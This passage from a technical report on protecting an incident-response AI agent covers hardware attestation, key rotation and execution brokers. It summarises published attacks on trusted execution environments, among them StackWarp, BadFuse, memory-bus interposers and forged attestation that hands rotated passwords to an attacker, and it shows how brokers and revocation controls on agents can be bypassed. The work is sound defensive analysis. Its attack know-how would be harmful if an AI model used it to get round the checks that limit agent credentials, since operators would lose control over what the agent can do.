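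The HSM looks clearly better for signing, but every signature needs a network call, which the host can block. The HSM must also be able to check attestation for each request. AWS's list of operations that accept an attestation document includes decryption and the generation of keys and random numbers, but not signing. A company with a signing key in KMS would have to restrict use of the key some other way, or have KMS generate a key pair and encrypt the private key so that only the TEE can decrypt it. An HSM also doesn't help with the database password.

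### Rotating a signing key

Suppose the tool client signs each revocation request, and the identity service accepts only signatures from a key it has on file. The company now wants to replace that key.

1. The tool client generates a new pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves.
2. The company's key registry sends a nonce. The tool client returns a report containing the nonce and the hash of the new public key, and signs the nonce with the new private key to prove that it holds it.
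3. The registry has the report verified and records the new public key.
4. The identity service and every other system that checks the tool client's signatures start to accept the new key alongside the old one.
5. The tool client switches to the new key. The other systems stop accepting new requests signed with the old one, and the tool client deletes the old private key.

Everyone keeps the old public key, as in any such rotation. If the old private key has leaked, the company should skip the overlap in step 4 and accept a short interruption.

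Attestation is especially useful after a key leaks. Many systems introduce a new key by signing it with the old one, but a thief who holds the old key could do the same. With attestation, the new key's authority comes from the attestation report, which the thief can't produce without running the approved code. Substituting another key on the way to the registry also fails, because its hash would not match the one in the report.

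If the registry is a certificate authority, the requester can include the evidence in its certificate request. The IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) notes that this request is a single message, so the requester must first fetch a nonce in a separate exchange. The later version, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), lets either the verifier or the relying party check the nonce.

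On AMD's SEV-SNP, as Sardar and colleagues explain, the software in the virtual machine supplies the hash in the report, and the firmware signs it without interpreting it. The signed report therefore doesn't show that the tool client used good random numbers to generate the new key, or that it kept the private key secret. Checking either requires reading the tool client's code.

### Approving new code and withdrawing old code

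Any change to the tool client changes its measurement, so the key service will refuse a patched version until someone approves its new measurement. For a routine update, the company approves the new measurement while the old one remains valid, moves the agent to the new version, confirms that the agent can get its credential, and then removes the old measurement.

If the old version has a serious flaw, the company faces a difficult choice about whether to remove its measurement before the patch is ready. Removing it early leaves the company without a working agent, possibly during a break-in, but waiting lets a vulnerable program keep collecting credentials. Early removal is probably right if people can revoke accounts by hand in the meantime, and the company should arrange that in advance.

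Withdrawal also doesn't protect secrets the old version has already received. The company has to rotate every credential that the vulnerable code could have obtained, which is another reason to prefer keys that stay in an HSM. Earlier attestation results may also remain valid, like the offline access tokens described earlier. If results last an hour, a machine that collected one a minute before the withdrawal can use it for another 59 minutes.

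An administrator can also start the old version again. The processor will run it and report its measurement accurately, because a TEE does not check whether code is out of date. Only the key service's refusal prevents the vulnerable version from receiving a credential. If an old disk image contains data encrypted under a key that the old code can still obtain, the company must also re-encrypt the current data under a new key.

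A policy that trusts any release from a named signer will also accept that signer's old releases unless it requires a minimum version number. Birkholz and colleagues allow for such a requirement, since their policies can compare a value with a range. AMD's chips derive each attestation key from the chip's own secrets and the version of its trusted firmware, so a verifier can tell which version a report comes from and refuse an old one.

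Operators, however, have good reason to go back to the previous version at times, for example when a new release crashes on its first real alert. To allow this, a company can keep the most recent earlier version that has no known security flaws on its approved list, but it needs to remove that version promptly if someone finds a flaw. The list also needs protection from rollback, because restoring an old copy would approve vulnerable versions that the company has since removed.

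### Who can approve malicious code

Attestation moves trust from the cloud administrator to whoever maintains the policy and the approved measurements. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change either. An attacker who adds a malicious tool client's measurement to the approved list does not need to break into a TEE, because the client will pass every check with a genuine processor, a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

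An attacker may not need to change the approved measurement. If an AWS key policy has several statements that allow access, one without an attestation condition lets callers bypass the condition in another. Prowler, which makes a tool for checking cloud settings, rates a missing condition as high severity because anyone with permission to decrypt can then use the key, including an intruder on the machine that hosts the enclave. In Azure, the release policy names the attestation service whose tokens Key Vault should accept. Microsoft says that Key Vault may accept tokens from any service that follows the expected format, so an attacker who can edit the policy might name their own service.

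Changing the policy should require at least two people, none of whom administers the agent's host. AWS records attested requests in its CloudTrail logs. Any decryption of the agent's credential without attestation should trigger its own alert.

Even an honest person who approves a measurement needs to know what code it represents. A measurement is a hash, which doesn't reveal how the program behaves. Forough and colleagues cite work arguing that evidence is only as useful as the relying party's ability to interpret the code identity behind it. The company might have reviewed the tool client's source, but the processor measures the finished program that the build server produces from it. An intruder on that server could add a few lines during compilation, and the company would then approve the hash of the altered program.

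Reproducible builds close this gap. Developers remove sources of variation, such as timestamps and file order, so that the same source, compiler and settings always produce exactly the same file. Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare hashes. If all the hashes match the approved measurement, an intruder could have tampered with the build only by compromising all of those machines or a compiler they share. This is realistic for a program as small as the protected relay in AEGIS, but much harder for a confidential virtual machine that contains a whole operating system.

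A match still does not show whether the source is good. A hash of a protected model's weights can show that nobody has swapped the model, but reviewing the source cannot establish how the model will respond to a misleading alert.

### Chains of agents and tools

The exchange described so far has one attester and one relying party, but a real incident may involve more. For example, a triage agent might pass the leaked-password alert to the security agent, which calls a tool server, which contacts the identity service. Each could run in a different kind of TEE, and different companies could operate them.

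If the triage agent has verified the security agent, and the security agent has verified the tool server, the triage agent still can't automatically trust the tool server. Forough and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem in May 2026. The security agent may have accepted any compliant virtual machine, whereas the triage agent's owner would have insisted on one particular program. It also matters whether anyone authorised the security agent to vouch for others.

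Delays also add up along the chain. Suppose the security agent accepts attestation results up to ten minutes old, and the triage agent relies on the security agent's statements for another ten minutes. The triage agent may then keep trusting the tool server for 20 minutes after the company withdraws the server's measurement.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to combine evidence from several parts. In a large network router, each slot produces its own evidence, which a main slot collects and sends to the verifier. This works because one owner knows what should be in every slot. An agent may choose its tools during the task, so nobody can list the expected parts in advance.

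Forough and colleagues found no attestation in the current specifications of two common protocols, MCP (for calling tools) and A2A (for delegating work between agents). AttestMCP, a proposed extension to MCP, lets a tool server prove which capabilities it has, but agents still have no standard way to check that the server runs in a TEE.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later position paper, proposes an identity card that binds an agent to its developer, code package, operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. Agents check one another before they cooperate, and each delegation can only narrow the existing permissions, so a tool server that received authority to disable one account could not pass on authority to disable two. This would address the scope of delegation, one of the items on Forough and colleagues' list. But the paper leaves detailed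 proofs and performance tests to later publications, so it is not yet known whether the system would work fast enough during an incident.

TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, adds attestation to existing programs without changing them and holds back their outgoing traffic until verification succeeds. It supports attestation in both directions and could make individual links safer, but it does not establish what one link's attestation result means for the next link.

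The general problem is unsolved, but a company can avoid most of it for sensitive actions by having the key service attest the tool client directly and ignore other agents' conclusions about it. The triage agent's assessment then affects whether anyone requests the revocation, but not which code receives the credential.

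## Attacks on the protected hardware

A TEE protects the security agent's tool client only if the processor works as its manufacturer describes, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around that protection. Some attacks require only control of the host's software, while others use traces that protected code leaves in hardware it shares with the host. The rest require attaching a device to the server's memory.

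An attack can break secrecy, which lets the attacker read protected data, or integrity, which lets the attacker change what protected code does. It can also break attestation, which lets the attacker produce a false report that passes verification. Broken attestation is especially damaging to key rotation because the company trusts the false report and sends the attacker the new secret.

### Malicious host software

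StackWarp, which became public in January 2026, lets a hypervisor interfere with programs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, traces the flaw to the part of the processor that tracks a program's position in its stack, where the program keeps temporary values and the addresses to which its functions return. An AMD core can run two streams of instructions at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). By changing a setting on one stream, the host can disturb a confidential virtual machine on the other. The hypervisor can make a program skip a check or use the wrong value, though it can't read the machine's memory this way.

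Using StackWarp on an EPYC 9124 server processor, the researchers logged in to a protected machine without its password in 7 of 10 attempts and gained administrator rights in 16 of 20. Each attempt took less than eight seconds, and failures did not crash the machine, so an attacker could keep trying. The attack breaks integrity directly, which can in turn break secrecy. The researchers recovered a private signing key by causing a single faulty signature, which worked in 49 of 100 attempts.

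The attack doesn't forge attestation reports, but a genuine report would show nothing wrong because it describes the code as it was at launch. The policy check is the obvious target in the tool client. A host that can make a login program accept a wrong password could probably make the tool client accept the incident team lead's account name, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers found the underlying flaw in all eight AMD processors they tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. Only two of the eight supported AMD's encryption for virtual machines, and neither was a Zen 5 chip, so the danger to Zen 5 servers is a strong inference. The researchers also took over an operating system's kernel in all ten attempts, but on a laptop processor that they list as not supporting that encryption. They found no similar effect on an Intel Xeon with TDX.

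Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to break attestation on EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. To derive the version-specific attestation keys described earlier, the chip starts from a secret root seed, $s_{255}$, and repeatedly applies a one-way hash function $H$:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version $v$ receives a key derived from $s_v$. It can hash $s_v$ further to calculate the values for older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to calculate those for newer ones. Anyone with the root seed can calculate the values for every version. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor that signs the reports, extracted the seed and could then forge a report for any firmware version.

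Shen and Qin's attack, BadFuse, requires control of the host and its firmware. Cloud operators and anyone who buys a used Milan server have that control. Installing newer firmware does not restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, since an attacker can forge a report that shows the newest version. Shen and Qin have published their code, so a cautious company would stop releasing secrets to Milan processors.

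Some host attacks need no flaw in the processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, describes one called BadAML. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware and contain small programs for the machine's kernel to run. A program in a malicious table can read and change private memory. Including the tables in the attestation measurement would expose a malicious table, provided the company checking the attestation knew which values to expect.

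### Leakage through shared hardware

Leakage mainly breaks secrecy. The host cannot read the protected code's data, but it can watch which memory locations the code uses and when. On Intel TDX, a malicious host can recover a user's prompt from one recording of the memory accesses made while software splits the prompt into tokens. A host could therefore learn that the agent had noticed the leaked database password. If the prompt contained the new password, the host might recover that too, so the tool client should attach credentials without passing them through the model.

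Encrypted memory can also reveal patterns if the host can watch it change. On Zen 5 server processors, AMD's Ciphertext Hiding can conceal the encrypted data from the hypervisor. To address other leaks, Zhang and colleagues note that programmers can write code whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret. This is realistic for the tool client's cryptographic code but much harder for software that processes text.

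### Devices on the memory bus

The memory bus carries data between the processor and its memory modules. In each of three attacks published in 2025, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

The processor encrypts the data on the bus, but current server TEEs use deterministic encryption. The same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer who has learned what a value stands for can recognise it later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel gave up that protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

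WireTap reads the bus without changing anything. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the attack to extract an SGX attestation key. According to the Ritual engineer's analysis, this took under 45 minutes.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. This allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). SEV-SNP's table of page owners does not prevent the attack because the redirection happens outside the processor.

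An earlier attack by some of the same researchers cost even less. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues broke SEV-SNP attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. Firmware now checks for the duplicate addresses BadRAM relied on, but according to a talk abstract from TU Graz, Battering RAM gets around those checks by creating the duplicates while the machine is running.

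TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. On an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. They could then sign reports for software running without protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running GPU work outside a TEE.

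On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report obtaining AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points to a likely reason: Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory. The AMD result still matters for revocation, because an attacker might steal the key the tool client uses to sign its requests.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
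|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX on 5th-generation Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker obtained | An SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory, including the power to change it | Intel's certification key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
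| What it breaks | Secrecy and attestation | Secrecy and integrity, and attestation if the attacker reads its keys | Secrecy on both, and attestation on Intel |

These costs are far below an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. But for TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also had to modify the host's operating system, so a visitor with only an interposer and a few minutes at the server could not have carried out the attack.

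### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD say these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice keeps the same position and adds 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the affected processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

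Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against redirected addresses. This mode might therefore stop an attack like Battering RAM, but an integrity check can't detect a device that only reads the bus, because the device doesn't alter any data.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the company trusts its cloud provider to guard the building, but it is harder to reconcile with the usual reason for buying a TEE. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. Under this exclusion, the company still has to trust whoever runs the chip not to open the server.

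### How rotation can deliver the new password to an attacker

An attacker can forge attestation without reaching the company's server. Suppose the attacker buys a used Intel server, extracts its attestation key in a workshop and obtains permission to call the company's key service. If the service accepts any genuine Intel machine that runs the approved tool client, it would also accept a false attestation signed with the extracted key.

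When the agent replaces the leaked database password, the attacker uses an ordinary computer to request the new one from the key service. The attacker uses the stolen attestation key to sign a report containing the tool client's approved measurement and the attacker's public key, and sends it in answer to the service's challenge. The report passes every check, so the service encrypts the new password for the attacker. The company then disables the old password, confirms that the database rejects it and closes the incident, while the attacker logs in with the new one.

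Rotating the password again only sends the new one to the attacker. If the company rotates it daily and discovers the forged attestation after 30 days, it will have handed over 30 passwords. The exposure ends only after the company stops accepting the stolen attestation key and then rotates the password once more.

The same forgery defeats the attested rotation of the tool client's signing key. The attacker can register their own public key as the tool client's new key, then sign a request to disable the incident team lead's account.

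According to the Ritual engineer, the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX. The network then sent them the secret seed it shares with trusted members.

A stolen Intel key would not work against AWS Nitro Enclaves, because AWS signs their attestation documents itself and its key service would reject a report signed with Intel's key. But customers still have to trust AWS, and according to the same analysis, Nitro Enclaves do not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do.

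The company may also be able to spot the theft. The real tool client will normally request the new password too, so the key service would release it twice, to two different processors. After a second release, the key service should block further requests and alert a person. An attacker who controls the network could prevent the second release by blocking the real tool client's connection, but then the reporting program would probably stop working.

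### Updates and withdrawn keys

Vendors and researchers have proposed several defences, and the table below compares how they fare against each class of attack.

| Defence | Malicious host software | Leakage | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or microcode update | Fixes StackWarp, but not a stolen Milan seed | Helps little; software must hide its own patterns | Countered BadRAM, but not the three 2025 attacks |
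| Withdrawing attestation keys | Helps after someone discovers the theft | No effect | Helps after someone discovers the theft |
| Proof of location | Excludes outsiders' machines | Little effect | Excludes outsiders' machines, but not the facility's staff |
| Root keys in an HSM | Limits what an intruder can take | Keeps the root key out of reach | Limits what an intruder can take |
| TEEs from two vendors | Helps if the flaw affects one vendor | Does not protect a secret that both hold | Helps if different operators run them |

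Microcode patches, which change the processor's built-in instructions, are the best defense against StackWarp, and AMD released them before the researchers published the attack. Switching off SMT also stops it. AMD has a setting that keeps the other instruction stream idle while a confidential virtual machine runs. The attestation report shows whether the setting is on, so a key release policy could require it. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the setting because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

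Updates can't fix the encryption weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine in current processors. The Battering RAM researchers also confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix their attack. Stopping these attacks requires new hardware that either encrypts the same data differently on every write or has memory built into the processor package. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned this stronger encryption, and that built-in memory is inflexible and limited in size.

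Withdrawing a compromised attestation key helps only after someone discovers the theft. The manufacturer may then take time to act, but *TEE Anchor* lets the organisation that manages a machine withdraw its own approval immediately. If a Milan chip's seed is stolen, the company has to reject the whole chip, because the attacker can calculate its keys for every firmware version.

### Proving where a machine stands

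Ordinary attestation reports from Intel and AMD identify the processor but not its location. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it in a basement and produce a TDX attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. At the time of that analysis, Google did not sign a statement tying the processor to its own facilities, though it was reportedly working on one.

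Several schemes add such a statement. AMD can issue a special attestation key to a registered cloud provider, while Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a list of its machines. *TEE Anchor* covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This check added about 5 milliseconds in the prototype, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

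This comparison would stop the attacker with the workshop, because the stolen key belongs to a processor that the company's provider has never certified, and the attacker can't transfer a certificate from another machine. A company with only a few servers could also list the processor identifiers of those servers in the key release policy.

Proof of location gives much less protection against the people who run the site. The threat model in *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and the certificate would remain valid even if a member of staff attached an interposer to a listed server. BadFuse creates a similar problem, because an administrator could use it to extract the seed from a certified Milan server with software alone.

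AMD's provider keys may not help there either. Shen and Qin explain that AMD's system protects a provider key with the chip's own attestation key when delivering it to the chip. If an administrator can calculate the attestation key, the provider key is probably at risk too.

### HSMs and a second vendor

If an HSM holds the company's root keys, such as the one that encrypts all its stored credentials, an attacker can't copy them by attacking a TEE, which makes recovery easier. But if the HSM uses attestation to authorize requests, an attacker with a forged report can still get it to decrypt the database password or sign a revocation.

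A company could also require TEEs from both Intel and AMD. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that a compromise of one vendor's supply chain would leave attestations from the other's hardware valid. This could work well for revocation. The identity service would disable the account only if both TEEs signed the request, so an attacker using StackWarp on the AMD machine would still need a way into the Intel one.

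However, a second TEE can make a password less safe. If both TEEs hold the complete database password, the attacker can steal it from whichever is weaker. The Ritual engineer says that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. Splitting a secret so that neither TEE ever holds all of it would avoid this problem but would be slower, and the database requires the whole password at login.

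Using hardware from different vendors also offers little protection if one operator runs both machines. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each worked on both Intel and AMD hardware, and an operator who can open one server can probably open the other.

### Who still faces a higher cost

A TEE still makes an attack much harder for another customer on the same hardware or a remote intruder who takes over the host. Instead of copying the tool client's credential, the intruder needs a flaw like StackWarp on an unpatched machine. The same applies to a cloud administrator who works only through software, provided the company rejects processors with known attestation failures. Outsiders with their own equipment also face an obstacle if the key service checks which processors it is communicating with.

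Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, thinks vendors should not promise customers that they no longer have to trust the host. She says, in a comment quoted by the Ritual engineer, that the technology makes compelled disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". The engineer adds that anyone attaching an interposer in a large data centre would have to get past guards and biometric checks, and would probably need several people, any of whom might report it.

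A dishonest operator with physical access avoids most of those obstacles. The operator already controls the host software that TEE.fail needs, employs the guards and can take a server offline under the pretext of maintenance. The operator also signs the certificate used to show that a trustworthy party holds the machine. If the attack succeeds on an Intel server, the attestation still rates the machine as up to date. Neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent this kind of attack. A company that fears its own provider should therefore require more than a valid attestation report before a new credential is issued or an account is disabled.

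## Checking authority at the moment of execution

If an attacker copies the credential that a security agent uses to disable accounts, the attacker can disable any account the agent could. Attestation controls which code receives the credential, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key can get around it. An execution broker is a separate service that holds the credential so that the agent never receives it. The broker checks each approved request and carries it out for the agent.

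### Why the agent should not keep the credential

A standing credential remains usable between tasks. An agent that rotates a database password once a month needs its credential for only a few seconds, but a standing credential lets the agent, and anyone who controls its host, change the password at any time that month.

The permissions behind a standing credential also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the fixes require. It recommends a minimal everyday role, with extra rights only while a task needs them, and warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent. It also recommends that every service receiving a request check the caller's role again, since the software coordinating the agent may have checked it badly or not at all.

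Temporary rights do not help much if the agent can obtain them whenever it asks, because whoever controls the host can ask too. Something outside the host has to check each request against an action that someone has approved. The protected tool client described earlier applies a general policy, such as a list of accounts the agent may disable, whereas a broker can require approval for a specific action on a specific target.

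### A certificate for one rotation

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), published in June, presents the most detailed design of this kind. The broker acts only on a signed certificate from a separate admission service, described in a companion paper, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026). When the agent proposes an action, the admission service turns the proposal into an exact contract, gathers evidence about the target and collects any approvals the company's policy requires.

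The required approvals depend on a weighted sum of how many systems the action reaches, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how uncertain the evidence is. The sum omits the harm caused by waiting, a gap it shares with the AWS and Microsoft tiers.

For the leaked database password, the certificate might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
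|---|---|
| Contract identifier | A unique number for this rotation |
| Contract | Replace the password of the reporting program's user on the orders database, with any limits and the risk level |
| Evidence | The database server's address and the current password version at approval |
| Validity window | 10:20 to 10:30 |
| Policy version | 14 |
| Revocation epoch | 7 |
| Nonce | A random value that works once |
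| Issuer | The company's admission service |
| Signature | The admission service's signature over all of the above |

The new password should not appear in the certificate, because the agent handles the certificate and could leak it.

### Running the rotation through eight checks

At 10:22 the agent sends the broker the certificate and a request to rotate the password. The table shows how the request proceeds in two cases. In one, nothing has changed since approval. In the other, somebody edited the password store at 10:21 and changed the database server listed in both the current and the pending password versions.

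| Check | What the broker compares | Nothing changed | Server address edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signature with the admission service's public key | Pass | Pass |
| Match | The requested operation, target and parameters with the contract, and the identifier and nonce with the certificate | Pass | Pass |
| Validity time | The time of execution with the window | Pass | Pass |
| Policy version | Version 14 with the version in force | Pass | Pass |
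| Revocation epoch | Epoch 7 with the current epoch | Pass | Pass |
| Drift | The evidence with the target's present state | Pass | Fail |
| Replay | The identifier and nonce with those already used | Pass | Not needed |
| Enforceable limits | The contract's limits with what the platform can enforce | Pass | Not needed |

In the successful run, the broker records the nonce as used before it does anything else. It then obtains a temporary credential for this one operation, starts the rotation and signs a record of the outcome.

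If the broker crashes at this point, it may be unable to determine whether the password has changed, and repeating the change is not safe. The broker therefore sends the target an identifier derived from the certificate and, after a crash, uses it to check with the target whether the change happened. If the target cannot reliably confirm this, the broker treats the certificate as spent and the agent has to seek approval again.

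The last check matters because cloud platforms cannot enforce every limit. AWS can restrict a credential to one kind of operation on one resource, but often not to particular values within the request. For those limits, He and Yu put a proxy in front of the platform to compare the full request with the contract. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses to act.

### When the target changes after approval

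In the failed run, the broker compares the evidence $E$ in the certificate with the target's state $S_t$ at the moment of execution. It considers only the variables that matter to the contract and allows a difference of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Distance}(\text{Project}(E), \text{Project}(S_t)) \le \varepsilon$$

The server address has changed, so the broker issues no credential and the proposal goes back for approval. AWS's rotation function would not have detected this edit, but the broker does because the admission service signed the original address.

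The leaked password keeps working in the meantime, however, so an attacker could cause drift deliberately to keep it valid. When He and Yu set $\varepsilon$ to zero, the broker rejected every request whose target had changed, even if only a description or a tag was different. In a simulation with other work running in the background, it rejected 4.2% of requests for this reason. For the rotation, the company should compare the server address and the database user but ignore tags. Repeated drift on an urgent request should also alert a person.

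The check does not catch an edit made before approval, because the wrong address then becomes part of the signed evidence. It also depends on the target reporting its state accurately. He and Yu acknowledge that cloud services can return out-of-date information, and whoever controls the service that answers the query could return the state in the certificate. A short gap also remains between the check and the change.

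### Cancelling approvals with an epoch

The revocation epoch is a single number that applies to every certificate. If the company learns that someone has been altering its alerts, it can raise the epoch from 7 to 8. The broker will then reject every certificate approved under epoch 7, so nobody has to work out which approvals relied on the altered alerts.

Raising the epoch is fast, but it also cancels the pending certificate for revoking the compromised service account, so the agent must get that action approved again during the incident. An attacker who can keep raising the epoch can block everything the agent does. Restoring an old copy of the epoch can also make cancelled certificates valid again if they have not expired. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the service that stores the epoch.

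*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a narrower design, with a separate epoch for each pair of an agent and the party it acts for. The epoch advances only when the agent's actual authority changes. An unchanged epoch therefore doesn't prove that a particular approval still holds, so the enforcing service has to check that separately. *Proof of Execution* (2026) records the cancellation of individual contracts in a log. A contract counts as valid if the log contains no cancellation before the time of execution, so anyone who can hide a log entry can make a cancelled contract pass as valid. A company could reasonably use a log for single mistakes and a global epoch for emergencies.

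### What the prototype did

He and Yu built the broker in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran three copies of it on AWS. They ran 5,000 trials for each configuration to measure its speed at changing a firewall rule on AWS and updating a program on Kubernetes, but did not measure password rotation.

| Measurement | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay added | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Delay exceeded in 1% of trials | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
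| Reading the target's state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Issuing the temporary credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Highest rate of requests | 820 per second | 240 per second |

The paper's conclusion gives 195 ms for AWS, which does not match its tables. Both figures are small compared with the second or more that a language model may take to answer. The state query and the new credential account for nearly all of the delay, while checking the signature and matching the contract take less than 0.3 ms.

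Each broker fetches the current revocation epoch every five seconds and caches it for no longer than that. After He and Yu raised the epoch, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start rejecting all the old certificates.

The tests also included 1,000 cases of each of nine attacks and faults, such as altered requests, reused nonces and an unreachable revocation service. The broker blocked every unauthorised change. A further 50 tests crashed the broker, half of them before it had contacted the target and half during or after contact. No change happened twice.

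He and Yu evaluated their own system and simulated the network failures and database crashes in a test environment. The perfect scores mostly confirm that the code follows its rules, since the system has a check written to stop each scenario. Even the requests without a valid certificate went to the broker, whose signature check rejected them. An attacker would more likely try to bypass the broker, which the reported tests do not cover.

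### How long a temporary credential outlives its approval

Suppose the company raises the epoch just after a broker has fetched the old one. For up to five seconds, that broker may still accept an old certificate and obtain a temporary credential. Raising the epoch does not cancel a credential that already exists. AWS sets a minimum life of 900 seconds for this type, and He and Yu report using 60-second tokens on Kubernetes. The longest exposure after the revocation is therefore about

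$$5 + 900 = 905 \text{ seconds on AWS}$$

$$5 + 60 = 65 \text{ seconds on Kubernetes}$$

The Kubernetes figure is doubtful. According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, service account tokens must last at least 600 seconds, and the source code in Kubernetes' *validation* (2025) sets the same minimum for token requests. With a 600-second token, the exposure would be about 605 seconds.

The agent never needs to see this credential, because the proxy can use it on the agent's behalf. Someone could still copy it from the broker or the proxy. The thief could use it only for the approved kind of operation on the approved target, but might be able to send it straight to AWS with values that the proxy would have refused, such as a new password of the thief's choice during a password rotation. He and Yu's deployment can reduce this risk by having AWS accept the credential only from the broker's own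 network connection.

The company can also cut the 905 seconds short. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke a temporary credential after it is issued, but AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so removing them has the same effect. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can block every session that began under a role before a chosen time. The console sets that time about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the new rule is still taking effect across AWS.

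This blocks everyone who shares the role, possibly including a broker in the middle of another urgent revocation. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a narrower rule that denies one session by its name or source identity. If the broker puts the certificate's identifier in either field, the company can stop that one credential and leave the others working. The rule may take a few minutes to apply, and the credential could still be used until it does.

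Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* describes a cleaner method, in which a token can be tied to a particular object in the cluster so that it remains valid only while that object exists. The broker could create one object for each certificate and delete it as soon as the action finished or the company cancelled the approval.

### When the broker cannot check for revocation

If a broker cannot reach the revocation service, its stored epoch expires within five seconds and it rejects every request. He and Yu chose this behaviour, called failing closed, so that an attacker cannot use revoked certificates by cutting the broker off from the service.

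An intruder who wants to keep the service account active benefits from the same rule. The intruder can stop the agent from disabling the account by blocking the broker's connection to the revocation service, without forging anything or tampering with the agent. The broker would record that it had blocked the agent's request as a safety measure, while the intruder kept reading the orders database.

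Failing closed can also turn an ordinary fault into an outage. In June 2025, a Google service that checks policies and quotas for cloud requests began to crash. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's explanation that a policy with blank fields had triggered code with no error handling. In a report that its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, Google proposed letting requests through when a check fails. This is sensible for quotas because a customer who briefly exceeds one does little harm. But a broker that did the same would accept cancelled certificates whenever someone cut its connection.

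He and Yu provide an emergency override, but a human operator has to be available to sign it under a separate policy. The broker still has to verify the signature and carry out the action, so the override can help when the revocation service is down but not when the broker is.

### A path that can only revoke

The company could also treat revocation differently from other changes by running a second, much simpler service that can only disable accounts and lock database logins. This service would be allowed to keep working when the revocation service was unreachable, because its mistakes could interrupt work but could not give anyone new access.

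Under GitHub's *Revocation*, anyone who finds a leaked token can revoke it without logging in, by submitting the token itself. GitHub cannot reactivate the token afterwards. GitHub (2026) says it emails the owner about the revocation and records it in the owner's security log. GitHub accepts up to 60 requests an hour, with at most 1,000 tokens in each.

The danger of giving strangers this power is limited because they can cancel only tokens they already have, and those tokens need cancelling anyway. The same rule would suit the leaked database password. The agent could submit the password from the public repository, and the revoke-only service would lock the corresponding login. An attacker who altered the agent's request could lock out the incident team lead only if they knew the lead's password.

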